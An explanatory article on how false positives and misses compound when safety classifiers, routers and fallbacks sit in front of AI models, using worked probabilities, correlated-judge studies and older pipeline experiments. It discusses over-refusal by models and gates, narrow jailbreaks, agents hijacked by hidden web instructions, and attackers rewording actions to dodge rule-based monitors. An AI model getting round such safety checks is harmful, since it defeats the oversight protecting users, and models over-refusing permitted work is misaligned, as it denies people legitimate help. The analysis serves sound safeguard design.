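# How errors compound when filters, routers and safety classifiers stand in front of an AI model

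## What stands between a request and the model

A commercial AI assistant consists of a large language model that writes the answers (the main model) and smaller programs that can stop a request, send it to a different model or interfere with the answer. A safety classifier judges whether a request or an answer is potentially harmful. A router chooses which of several models answers, based on cost, difficulty or safety. A gate is any classifier, filter or router that decides whether the system answers a request, and with which model. A cascade is a chain in which each stage decides what the next one receives, and a gate is upstream of the model whose work depends on its decision. The main model cannot correct an upstream mistake, because the request may never reach it.

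Developers install gates because no single protection is enough on its own. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, combines several. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists protections including training the model to decline dangerous requests, running classifiers during the conversation, and analyzing patterns of misuse afterward. Of these, the classifiers affect ordinary users most because they act immediately and on every exchange.

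### One request from end to end

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a login page crashes. Along with the question, the assistant sends the conversation so far, the source files and perhaps some search results, and the input classifier reads all of it. An old security note in the code folder may affect the classifier's decision as much as the question does. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that the checks cover memory, connected services, web results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

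The input check is often itself a small cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first classifier can flag liberally because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. The design cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single classifier of similar robustness.

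Anthropic uses the same two steps for the cybersecurity gates of Claude Fable 5, the model it released to the public in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the first step is a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). The probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from both steps are combined to decide whether to block the request. Harmless requests that the probe flags by mistake therefore get a second check, but harmful requests that it misses do not.

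If the request passes, a product with several models may still have a router that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The model that receives the request may itself refuse. An output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, tells programmers to expect refusals both before and during output, and to treat a partial answer as incomplete. Other companies use comparable checks. Ahead of the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity.

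The user receives the main model's answer, a refusal, or a fallback, in which the system hands the flagged request to a less capable model. A chatbot question goes through this process once, but a coding agent goes through it many times because it sends the results of each command back as a new request. The gates can err on every one of those requests.

### Errors, thresholds and the safety margin

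A gate makes a false positive when it treats a harmless request or answer as harmful, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Classifiers typically produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the gate acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

The invented figures below show how this works out for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, at two settings of the same classifier.

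| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 80 | 97 |
| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 20 | 3 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 99 | 495 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,801 | 9,405 |

The gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests at the higher threshold and 5% at the lower one. Because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, they make up more than half of everything blocked at the higher threshold (99 of 179) and about five-sixths at the lower one (495 of 592). Lowering the threshold stops 17 more harmful requests but also blocks 396 more harmless ones, or about 23 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 17 would have done and how much work depended on the 396, and these counts don't measure either.

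A developer may deliberately choose the lower threshold, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Those probably harmless requests are the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, knowing that users would find it frustrating. It did so partly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a system into answering requests it should block. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get an attacker only slightly past the boundary of what is blocked. When the margin is wide, the requests just past it are mostly harmless, so the attacker gains little from these jailbreaks.

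Moving a classifier's threshold only trades wrongly blocked requests for missed harmful ones, or the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but building one takes new rules and new training. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, then retrained it. This was one of several changes to the Fable gates that year.

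How a developer defines "false positive" affects every error rate it publishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block." This definition leaves out some harmless uses. A scientist who grows a pathogen to make a vaccine does harmless work, but the request is dual-use (the same knowledge could serve a weapon), and Anthropic intends its classifier to block it. The block therefore doesn't count as a false positive, even though the scientist loses the use of the model. A developer could bring its false positive rate close to zero while a whole profession remained shut out, and in August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

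### Refusing, substituting and altering

The simplest thing a gate can do is refuse a request. In an app, the user sees the refusal and can react. A refusal is easier to miss in the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests, because it arrives as a successful response with the reason "refusal" attached. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will not detect it. A program that checks only for errors could mistake an empty reply for a completed step.

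Substituting a weaker model may do no harm on an easy question. The loss in quality depends on how far apart the two models are on the task and how long the substitution lasts. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back, and Anthropic cautions that going back may trigger the same gate again because the text that triggered it is still in the conversation. The API has a similar mechanism called sticky routing, which can send later requests in a conversation that fell back straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic explains that the content of these later answers has no marker of a handoff because no model declined on that turn, so a developer has to check the usage record to see which model replied. One false positive can therefore lower the quality of many steps that no classifier flagged.

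The handoff can lose work. If a gate interrupts an answer while it is streaming to the user, the fallback model receives the text written so far but not the main model's reasoning or tool calls. A refusal affects less of the work when several agents share a task. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) note in their developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that only the agent that met the refusal moves to the weaker model, while the others continue on Fable.

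A substitution can also end in a refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. The fallback model can also have its own safety systems. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back to the older Opus 4.8, which does. If every model in the chain declines, the final refusal stands, according to the manual for testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

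Altering the answer without telling the user is the rarest of the three, with one well-documented case. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against requests for help in building frontier AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the original description. The safeguard would make the model's answers less effective, without this being visible to the user, instead of handing the request to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, by using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations that push its behavior in a chosen direction) or by fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry among researchers, the company replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback and recorded the change in a revision of June 11, two days after the launch.

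The safeguard affected a tiny share of traffic, but it shows a limit on what outsiders can measure. They can count refusals and labeled fallbacks but not altered answers, because a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an ordinary bad one. Anthropic also disclosed that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, which a user could not have traced to a gate.

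### When the model itself says no

Main models refuse harmless requests too. The general term is over-refusal, whether the model or a gate refuses, and the two can look identical to the user. Bricken and colleagues point out that developers see both under the same "refusal" label, with a separate category field that shows which classifier, if any, was responsible.

A model's own refusal comes from its training, and the user can sometimes change it by explaining the request or adding context. A gate is a separate system with its own rules and training data. After a gate refuses, sending the same request to the same model only produces another refusal, so the user's practical options are to edit the text or use a different model. Developers have to retrain the main model to correct its refusals, but they can correct a gate's by retraining or retuning a much smaller classifier, without changing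 the main model.

Confusing the model with the gates in front of it leads to wrong conclusions from test results. Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for the model behind Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. At the same launch, it announced classifiers that it knew would catch harmless requests in cybersecurity and biology. Both can be true because a good score on the first group of subjects is almost no evidence about the gates that guard cybersecurity and biology.

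In some designs, an upstream flag makes the model itself stricter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the main model to adjust its refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk. The model does the refusing, but if the flag is wrong, retraining the model would not be the obvious fix.

### One model under two names

The effect of gates is usually hard to isolate, because products that differ in their gates also differ in their models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products that avoid this problem, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic released Fable to the general public with a set of new classifiers, and Mythos to a small group of vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, which gives defenders of critical software early access to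 powerful models. Anthropic tells developers that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that make Fable decline requests.

Fable's new classifiers cover four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model by training another one on its output
- frontier AI development, such as the design of specialized chips or the systems that train very large models

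What happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model, according to section 1.5 of Anthropic's system card. In the Claude apps, whether on the web, a computer or a phone, the newest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model it was. By default, the API returns a refusal with a category attached, and developers who want a fallback have to set one up. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, with no setting to change that.

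By the autumn of 2026, the apps chose the fallback model by category, sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The API's default routing also picks the fallback by category, and Anthropic recommends no fallback at all for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A classifier that puts a harmless request in the wrong category can therefore cause it to be refused instead of sent to a weaker model.

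Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, a consistent gap between them on the same tasks, run in the same way, must come from the gates and from how the fallback model handles the requests passed to it. Much of the best evidence on how much gates degrade results comes from same-weights comparisons like this one. However, few outsiders can run this comparison, since Mythos is restricted, and "Mythos" does not always mean a model with every gate off. In its launch announcement Anthropic wrote of safeguards lifted "in some areas," and it planned a program for biologists that would remove the biology gates and keep the cybersecurity ones. Fable at launch was also unusually strict, because Anthropic had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

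Even an exact error rate for one classifier doesn't show how much correct work the whole system loses to its filters, routers and classifiers, which is what the evidence has to establish. At the lower threshold in the table, the classifier wrongly flags 495 of 9,900 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose those 9,900 requests are the steps of 495 tasks, 20 steps each. The errors might affect only about 25 tasks if they cluster, but they affect all 495 if they are spread evenly. An affected task may still succeed, since the fallback model may do the step just as well or the agent may find another route.

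## Theory: how errors add up along a chain

How often a gate's errors spoil a user's task depends on how many decisions the task involves, how the gates combine, how rare harmful requests are, which requests the gates stop, and whether anything later in the chain can reverse a mistake.

### Repeated checks

Suppose a gate wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless calls, where a call is one request sent to the model. The chance that a harmless call passes is 1 − *f*. If every call carries the same risk and the outcomes are independent, the chance that *n* harmless calls all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

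The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of live traffic. If *f* is 0.05%, the chance that 100 calls all pass is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one false flag is about 5%. Over 1,000 calls it is 39%. The true rate of false flags is somewhat lower, because that figure includes correct flags. But the 0.05% covers only classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a product that also screens for other subjects would have a higher rate.

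| False flags per call | Over 20 calls | Over 100 calls | Over 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Radioactive decay follows the same mathematics, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies to the mistakes agents make themselves. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. By the same reasoning, a gate with a false flag rate of 0.05% has a half-life of about 1,386 calls, meaning half of all sessions of that length will have had a false flag. A user who wants a 99% chance of an uninterrupted session can make only about 20 calls.

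Breast cancer screening data provide a rough check of the formula. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analyzed nearly three million screening examinations in the United States. Of the yearly digital mammograms, 8.2% led to a false-positive recall, meaning that the clinic called a woman back and found no cancer. At that yearly rate, the formula gives a 57.5% chance of at least one false recall in ten years, and the study estimated 56.3%. The two figures are close, but this isn't a clean test because the study's estimate also allows for women who die or develop cancer along the way.

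### When false flags cluster

Calls to a gate are rarely independent, because text that triggered one flag stays in the conversation and can trigger the next. At a false flag rate of 0.05%, 1,000 sessions of 100 calls each would produce 50 false flags. These would hit about 49 sessions if they were independent, but only five if they came in bunches of ten per session, and they would disrupt each of those five much more.

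Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* calls is between *f* and *n* × *f*. For 100 calls at 0.05% per call, the range is 0.05% to 5%. Assuming independent errors gives 4.9%, which is close to the worst case for the average session.

But it can be far too optimistic for a particular group of users. Suppose 1% of sessions involve biology, and the gate wrongly flags 5% of the calls in those sessions and no others. The published error rate, averaged over all calls, would still be 0.05%. Over 100 calls, the gate would interrupt only about 1% of all sessions, but 99% of the biology sessions.

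Milder differences between users change the total much less. Ho and colleagues estimated ten-year false recall rates for women in their forties who had a yearly tomosynthesis scan, a three-dimensional mammogram. The rate was 31.0% for women with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67.3% for women with extremely dense breasts, or about 3.6% and 10.6% per scan. For a group split equally between the two, applying the formula to the average per-scan rate gives 52%, while the correct figure is 49%. A threefold difference in risk changes the total by only three points, so clustering has to be severe to greatly reduce the number of sessions affected.

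Clustering can also make a gate's flag rate seem to fall as a session goes on. Sessions on sensitive subjects tend to get their first flag early. Sessions still unflagged after 500 calls are mostly on safe subjects, so their flag rate is lower even if no individual session's rate changed. The same problem arose with agents' own failures. In 2026 Ord gave up the constant-rate hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure rates fall as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that success rates plotted against task length can't establish such a fall, because a mix of tasks with different but constant failure rates can produce the same curve.

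Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of the risk of failure therefore depends on the particular task. Rerunning identical sessions through a gate would similarly show how much of its error depends on the particular content.

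### Several gates on one request

A request often passes several gates, and the rule for combining their decisions matters as much as their individual error rates. Suppose three gates each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and catch 95% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| The system blocks when | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
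|---|---|---|
| any gate flags | 2.97% | 99.99% |
| at least two gates flag | 0.03% | 99.3% |
| all three gates flag | 0.0001% | 85.7% |

When any gate can block, the false positive rates nearly add up, and they reach the full 3% if the three gates never err on the same harmless request. When all three must agree, the rates multiply. False positives fall to one in a million, but detection also falls to 0.857 (0.95³), so the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 5% to about 14%. If the three gates always err on the same requests, all three rules give 1% false positives and 95% detection, the same as a single gate.

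Face detection is the classic example of a long chain in which every stage must agree. The detector in Viola and Jones's *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001) divides a photograph into many small, overlapping windows and runs each one through a series of classifiers. Any classifier can reject a window, and the rejection is final. In their example, each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the windows without a face. The whole chain then keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of the other windows. Starting with 1,000 faces and a million other windows, it ends with about 904 faces and six false alarms. The chain rejects non-faces far better than any single stage does, but losing 1% of the remaining faces at each stage adds up to a loss of about 10% overall.

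This multiplication does not require independence, because Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the windows that reach it. The low combined false positive rate is hard to achieve in practice because the tenth stage must reject 70% of the windows that the first nine wrongly passed. Viola and Jones therefore trained later stages on the false alarms of earlier ones. They noted that later stages face harder cases and have higher false positive rates at a given detection rate. A developer who tests ten classifiers separately on ordinary examples and multiplies the results is assuming independence.

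### How independent gates are in practice

The share of harmful requests that two gates both miss depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. If the gates miss fractions *p* and *q* of harmful requests, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives this share as *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). When the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the share is *pq*. A positive correlation makes it larger.

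*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this penalty on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that the gates should have blocked. Two judges (language models asked whether an action was safe) each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Yang then paired one judge with 174 rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the second judge did, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

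The less accurate partner was more useful because it failed on different actions. Yang also added a set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. No attacker adapted to the gates in these tests, and the rules had already been patched using some of the test cases. On the set of actions from outside the project, the rules alone missed 52.9%, so their independence from the judges helps much less on unfamiliar material.

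Other research suggests why one language model is a poor check on another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge. Such correlation makes the middle row of the table, where two of three gates must agree, less attractive than it looks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives the example of three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time if their errors were independent, but 11.4% at a correlation of 0.6.

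The effect of correlation on false positives depends on the rule for blocking. Suppose two gates each have a 1% false positive rate, and borrow the correlation of 0.43 from Yang's judges, although Yang measured it on misses. Both gates then flag the same harmless request 0.44% of the time, instead of 0.01%. If either gate can block, the correlation helps users slightly by lowering the total false positive rate from 1.99% to 1.56%. If both must flag a request to block it, the correlation raises the false positive rate to 44 times the 0.01% a developer would expect from multiplying the two rates.

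Even a good estimate of correlation may not predict how an assembled chain behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards in front of Vicuna-7B, a small older model, and tested them on harmless prompts. The chain would have refused 39% of the prompts if the safeguards' refusals had overlapped completely, and 81% if they had been independent. Combining the results from testing each safeguard separately gave 60%. The assembled chain refused 83%, even though Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the four safeguards with adjustable thresholds to block just 1% of a separate collection of general instructions. One plausible reason is that some safeguards change the text the next one receives, for example by scrambling characters or adding a prefix, whereas the formulas assume that every safeguard receives the same text.

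### Why most flags can be wrong

A gate can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base rate is how common the target is, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting an alarm.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the gate flags 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flags, or 1.9%, are correct.

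Catching more harmful requests barely changes this. Even if the gate caught all 100, only 2.0% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false positives helps much more. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, 16% of the flags are correct, and at 0.01%, which is also the share of requests that are harmful, about half are. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. In Axelsson's example, a small office produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means only about 2% of its alarms are correct. For two-thirds to be correct, the rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000.

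The same gate's flags are correct far more often when harmful requests are more common. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, 66% of its flags would be correct, compared with 99.5% on a test set where half the prompts are harmful. High precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where almost all requests are harmless.

The base rate also explains why a second check on flagged requests is so effective. Suppose the first stage flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. That is far too many to refuse, but harmful requests are about 20 times as common among the flagged requests as among all requests. If a second stage catches 95 of those 99 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it sees, the final count is 95 correct flags and 500 false ones. Detection is the same as for the single gate, with a tenth of the false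 positives. As with the face detector, the second stage must achieve that 1% on suspicious-looking requests, which is harder than achieving it on ordinary ones.

Axelsson worried that a security officer who kept investigating false alarms would start to ignore all alarms. An automatic gate acts on its 5,000th false flag just as it did on its first, so the false flags burden users instead. The 95 correct flags may still prevent enough harm to justify that burden.

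### Which requests the gate takes away

The damage from a false flag depends on how the main model would have handled the request. Let *f* now be the share of all requests that the gate flags in a test where every request is harmless. The system's accuracy is (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*, where *a* is its accuracy on the requests that pass and *b* is its accuracy on the flagged ones after a fallback or refusal. Suppose the gate flags 5% of requests, the main model gets 90% of the passed requests right, and the fallback model gets 60% of the flagged ones right. The system's accuracy is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

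The gate lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5% only if the main model would also have got 90% of the flagged requests right. More generally, the loss in accuracy is *f* times the difference between the two models' accuracy on the flagged requests. That difference is usually small on easy work but can be large on hard work.

Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard. The main model gets 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right, and the fallback model gets 96% and 30%. Without a gate, the main model scores 92.4% overall. A gate that sends 5% of requests to the fallback model has these effects:

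| Requests that the gate flags | Gap between the models | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| easy ones only | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| a random mix | 9.6 points | 0.48 points |
| hard ones only | 40 points | 2.0 points |

The flag rate is the same in every row, but the loss in the last row is 20 times the loss in the first. Safety classifiers may well produce something like the last row, because they are built to detect advanced work in subjects such as biology and computer security. The loss would shrink again on problems so hard that both models fail.

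If the gate refuses instead of handing the request to another model, *b* is zero and the pattern reverses. Refusing easy requests loses 4.9 points and refusing hard ones loses 3.5, because the main model would have failed many of the hard ones anyway. This calculation weights every request equally, but a user who pays for the stronger model specifically to do the hard ones might weight them differently.

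Selection can also make a gated system look better than it is. In the last row of the table, the requests that pass are easier on average, and the main model gets 93.6% of them right. An evaluator who drops the flagged requests from the score would report an improvement from 92.4% to 93.6%, even though the whole system's accuracy fell to 90.4%.

Small losses per request add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes 82% of its tasks. If 5% of steps are flagged at random and sent to a model whose success rate is 10 points lower, the average success rate per step falls to 98.5% and the share of completed tasks falls to 74%. An agent that can notice and repair a failed step fails fewer tasks.

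### Decisions that later stages cannot undo

A gate that reduces its classifier's score to a yes or no discards most of the information in that score. It treats a request that barely crosses the threshold the same as one that is almost certainly harmful. If the gate passes on the full score instead, a later stage can still make any decision it could have made from the yes or no. The best decision available to that stage is therefore never worse, and it is often better.

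When a gate refuses a request, later models can't use evidence that the request is harmless. In the base-rate example, the gate flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 190, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 53. Suppose the rest of the project contains a detail that is ten times as common among harmless users as among harmful ones, such as a hospital's own inventory of its equipment. A later model that took this detail into account would put the odds at about 1 in 530, but only if the gate had let the request through.

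Combining yes-or-no verdicts causes both false alarms and misses. Suppose two classifiers have independent evidence, and each flags a request when its own evidence raises the odds of harm by a factor of at least 20. If one classifier's evidence raises the odds by a factor of 25 and the other's lowers them by the same factor, the evidence cancels out, but a system in which either classifier can block will still refuse the request. If each classifier's evidence raises the odds by a factor of five, the combined factor of 25 is over the threshold, but neither classifier flags the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this problem for suspicious exchanges by basing the final decision on a weighted average of two scores.

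There are good reasons to decide early anyway, most commonly to save computation. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten small classifiers with one large classifier using the same total number of image features. Accuracy was about the same, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster because its first stage discarded most of the image windows. Little useful information is lost when the first stage is nearly always right about what it discards. In their full face detector, the first classifier used two features and rejected about 60% of non-faces while keeping almost every face.

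Speed also matters when harm is immediate. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database with one command, and reviewing the command after it runs is too late to prevent the loss.

The third reason is that an attacker may have manipulated the main model. If hidden instructions on a web page have taken over an agent, letting that agent overrule the gate would give the attacker control of both. Yang's tests assume the agent is already compromised and show the gates only the action it proposes, so a persuasive explanation from the agent has no effect on the rule layer. The protection is incomplete because the attacker also controls the wording of the action and can try to avoid every pattern in the rules. Preventing the model from overruling the gate also means that a properly working model can't correct the gate's mistakes.

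A compromise is to decide only the clear cases early. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for Google's Gemini models, describes a probe with two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model that needs more computing power judges those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart uses more computing power but leaves fewer doubtful cases to the probe.

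## Experiments on older pipelines: language processing, speech translation and image captioning

Engineers built captioning, translation and text-analysis software as pipelines long before developers put safety classifiers in front of language models. In a pipeline, each program works on the output of the one before it, so researchers can correct one program's output and see how the final result changes. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial filters, routers and safety classifiers, so the older experiments offer some of the most direct evidence of how much an early mistake affects the final output.

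### Replacing one part's output with the right answer

The method has four steps:

1. Run the whole system on a set of test cases and score the final results.
2. Pick one component and replace its output with the correct answer in every case, using existing human labels or people paid to make corrections.
3. Feed the corrected output to the remaining components, leaving those unchanged, and score the final results again.
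4. Repeat this for the other components, alone and in combination. An earlier component has to be corrected before a later one, because the later one then receives different input and makes different mistakes.

The change in score between steps 1 and 3 shows how much the component's errors lower the whole system's score. Suppose a transcriber feeds a translator, and 70% of the translations are acceptable. If perfect transcripts raise that to 85%, transcription errors account for the 15-point difference. The transcriber might get 3% of words wrong or 30%, since the test measures only how its errors affect the final translations. The 15 points are an upper limit on the gain from improving the transcriber, because nobody can build a perfect one, and the figure applies only to this translator.

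### An image-captioning system repaired by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists what is in the picture, using a 1,000-word vocabulary. A language model turns those words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the candidates with the picture and picks one.

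Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 images. They also corrected each component's output by editing the detector's word list, striking out captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and choosing the best of the reranker's top ten. After each correction, the rest of the system ran again and workers rated the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| none | 57.8% |
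| visual detector | 68.0% |
| language model | 59.3% |
| reranker | 73.6% |
| all three | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered more than the detector, although the system's designers had expected the opposite. This is partly because the reranker comes last, so a better choice of caption directly becomes the output. Corrections to the detector must first pass through the language model, which may not use them. For one photograph, the word list correctly included "horse," but the language model assigned the unusual scene such a low probability that none of its captions described it.

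The reranker can only choose from the captions it receives. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the top ten, although there may have been a better one further down the list of 500.

A few corrections made the captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer." After workers corrected the list, the language model, which gave a bear in glasses a low probability, produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop could be chance, but it is surprising that correct information brought no gain. Nushi and colleagues point out that designers may tune later components to suppress the mistakes of earlier ones, in which case correct input can cause new failures.

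### Passing on several guesses

The captioning system's language model passed on 500 candidates, but many text-analysis pipelines passed on only their single best guess at each stage. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) instead drew an analysis at random from each stage, in proportion to the probability that the stage gave it, and passed that to the next stage. They ran the pipeline many times and took the most common final answer. This method treats the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each depends on earlier ones, and approximates the most probable final answer.

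An invented example shows why sampling helps. A grammar program gives a 40% probability to a reading in which a contract binds the buyer, and 30% to each of two readings in which it binds the seller. A pipeline that keeps only the most probable reading will answer "the buyer." If it samples readings instead, about 60% of runs will answer "the seller," the more probable answer. Sampling passes the first stage's uncertainty to the later stages without making any component more accurate.

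Finkel and colleagues tested sampling on two tasks: working out who did what to whom in a sentence, and judging whether one statement follows from another. It improved the results on both.

### Improvements that make the whole worse

The later components in the captioning experiment were not retrained, so retraining them might have solved the teddy-bear problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that retraining is not always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves a component by its own measure but worsens a downstream component, even after engineers retrain the downstream component on the new input.

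Wu and colleagues tested a system that could be part of a self-driving car. One model estimates depth from two photographs taken side by side, using disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. Two detectors then use the model's output to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues changed the error that the depth model minimizes in training, which lowered its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors. The table gives each detector's average precision, scored from 0 to 100 (higher is better), for two designs of detector.

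| Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | Correct depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The last column again shows results from the replacement method. Perfect depths would raise the scores by 19 to 28 points, but slightly better depths lowered three of the four scores. The fourth also fell, from 50.5 to 48.3, when Wu and colleagues scored the detections on a map seen from above.

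Detection of cars and pedestrians seems to have worsened for different reasons. With the new depth model, error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 meters but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most of the cars were in the farther range, so the depth estimates needed to find them got worse even though the average error fell.

The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 meters, where the depth estimates had improved. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised one design's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and the other's from 44.1 to 46.1. They don't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs, so the one-point drops for cars are weak evidence by themselves. The seven-point drop for pedestrians, which became a gain when the training data changed,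 is more convincing.

Wu and colleagues also describe how the problem can arise when two components feed a third. If one of the two improves by becoming more like the other, the third loses information that only the weaker version of that component supplied. The same would happen if a developer replaced Yang's text-matching rules with the second language-model judge. The judge is more accurate than the rules, but about four times as many harmful actions would get past both gates.

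Changes that are safe individually can also cause harm when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that repeatedly revises its own instructions. In one run, it accepted seven such changes at once, and together they reversed its balance between the two kinds of error, so that it recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds of revision did not undo the damage. This was a single run, but the detector does the same kind of job as a safety classifier, and testing each change separately would not have caught the problem.

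### Chained and single-model speech translation

A speech translation system can chain a transcriber to a translator or use one model that goes straight from audio to translated text. The usual objection to the chain is that the translator has no access to the audio, so it can't check a misheard word and loses the speaker's tone of voice. But developers can train each part of the chain on much more data and replace either part separately.

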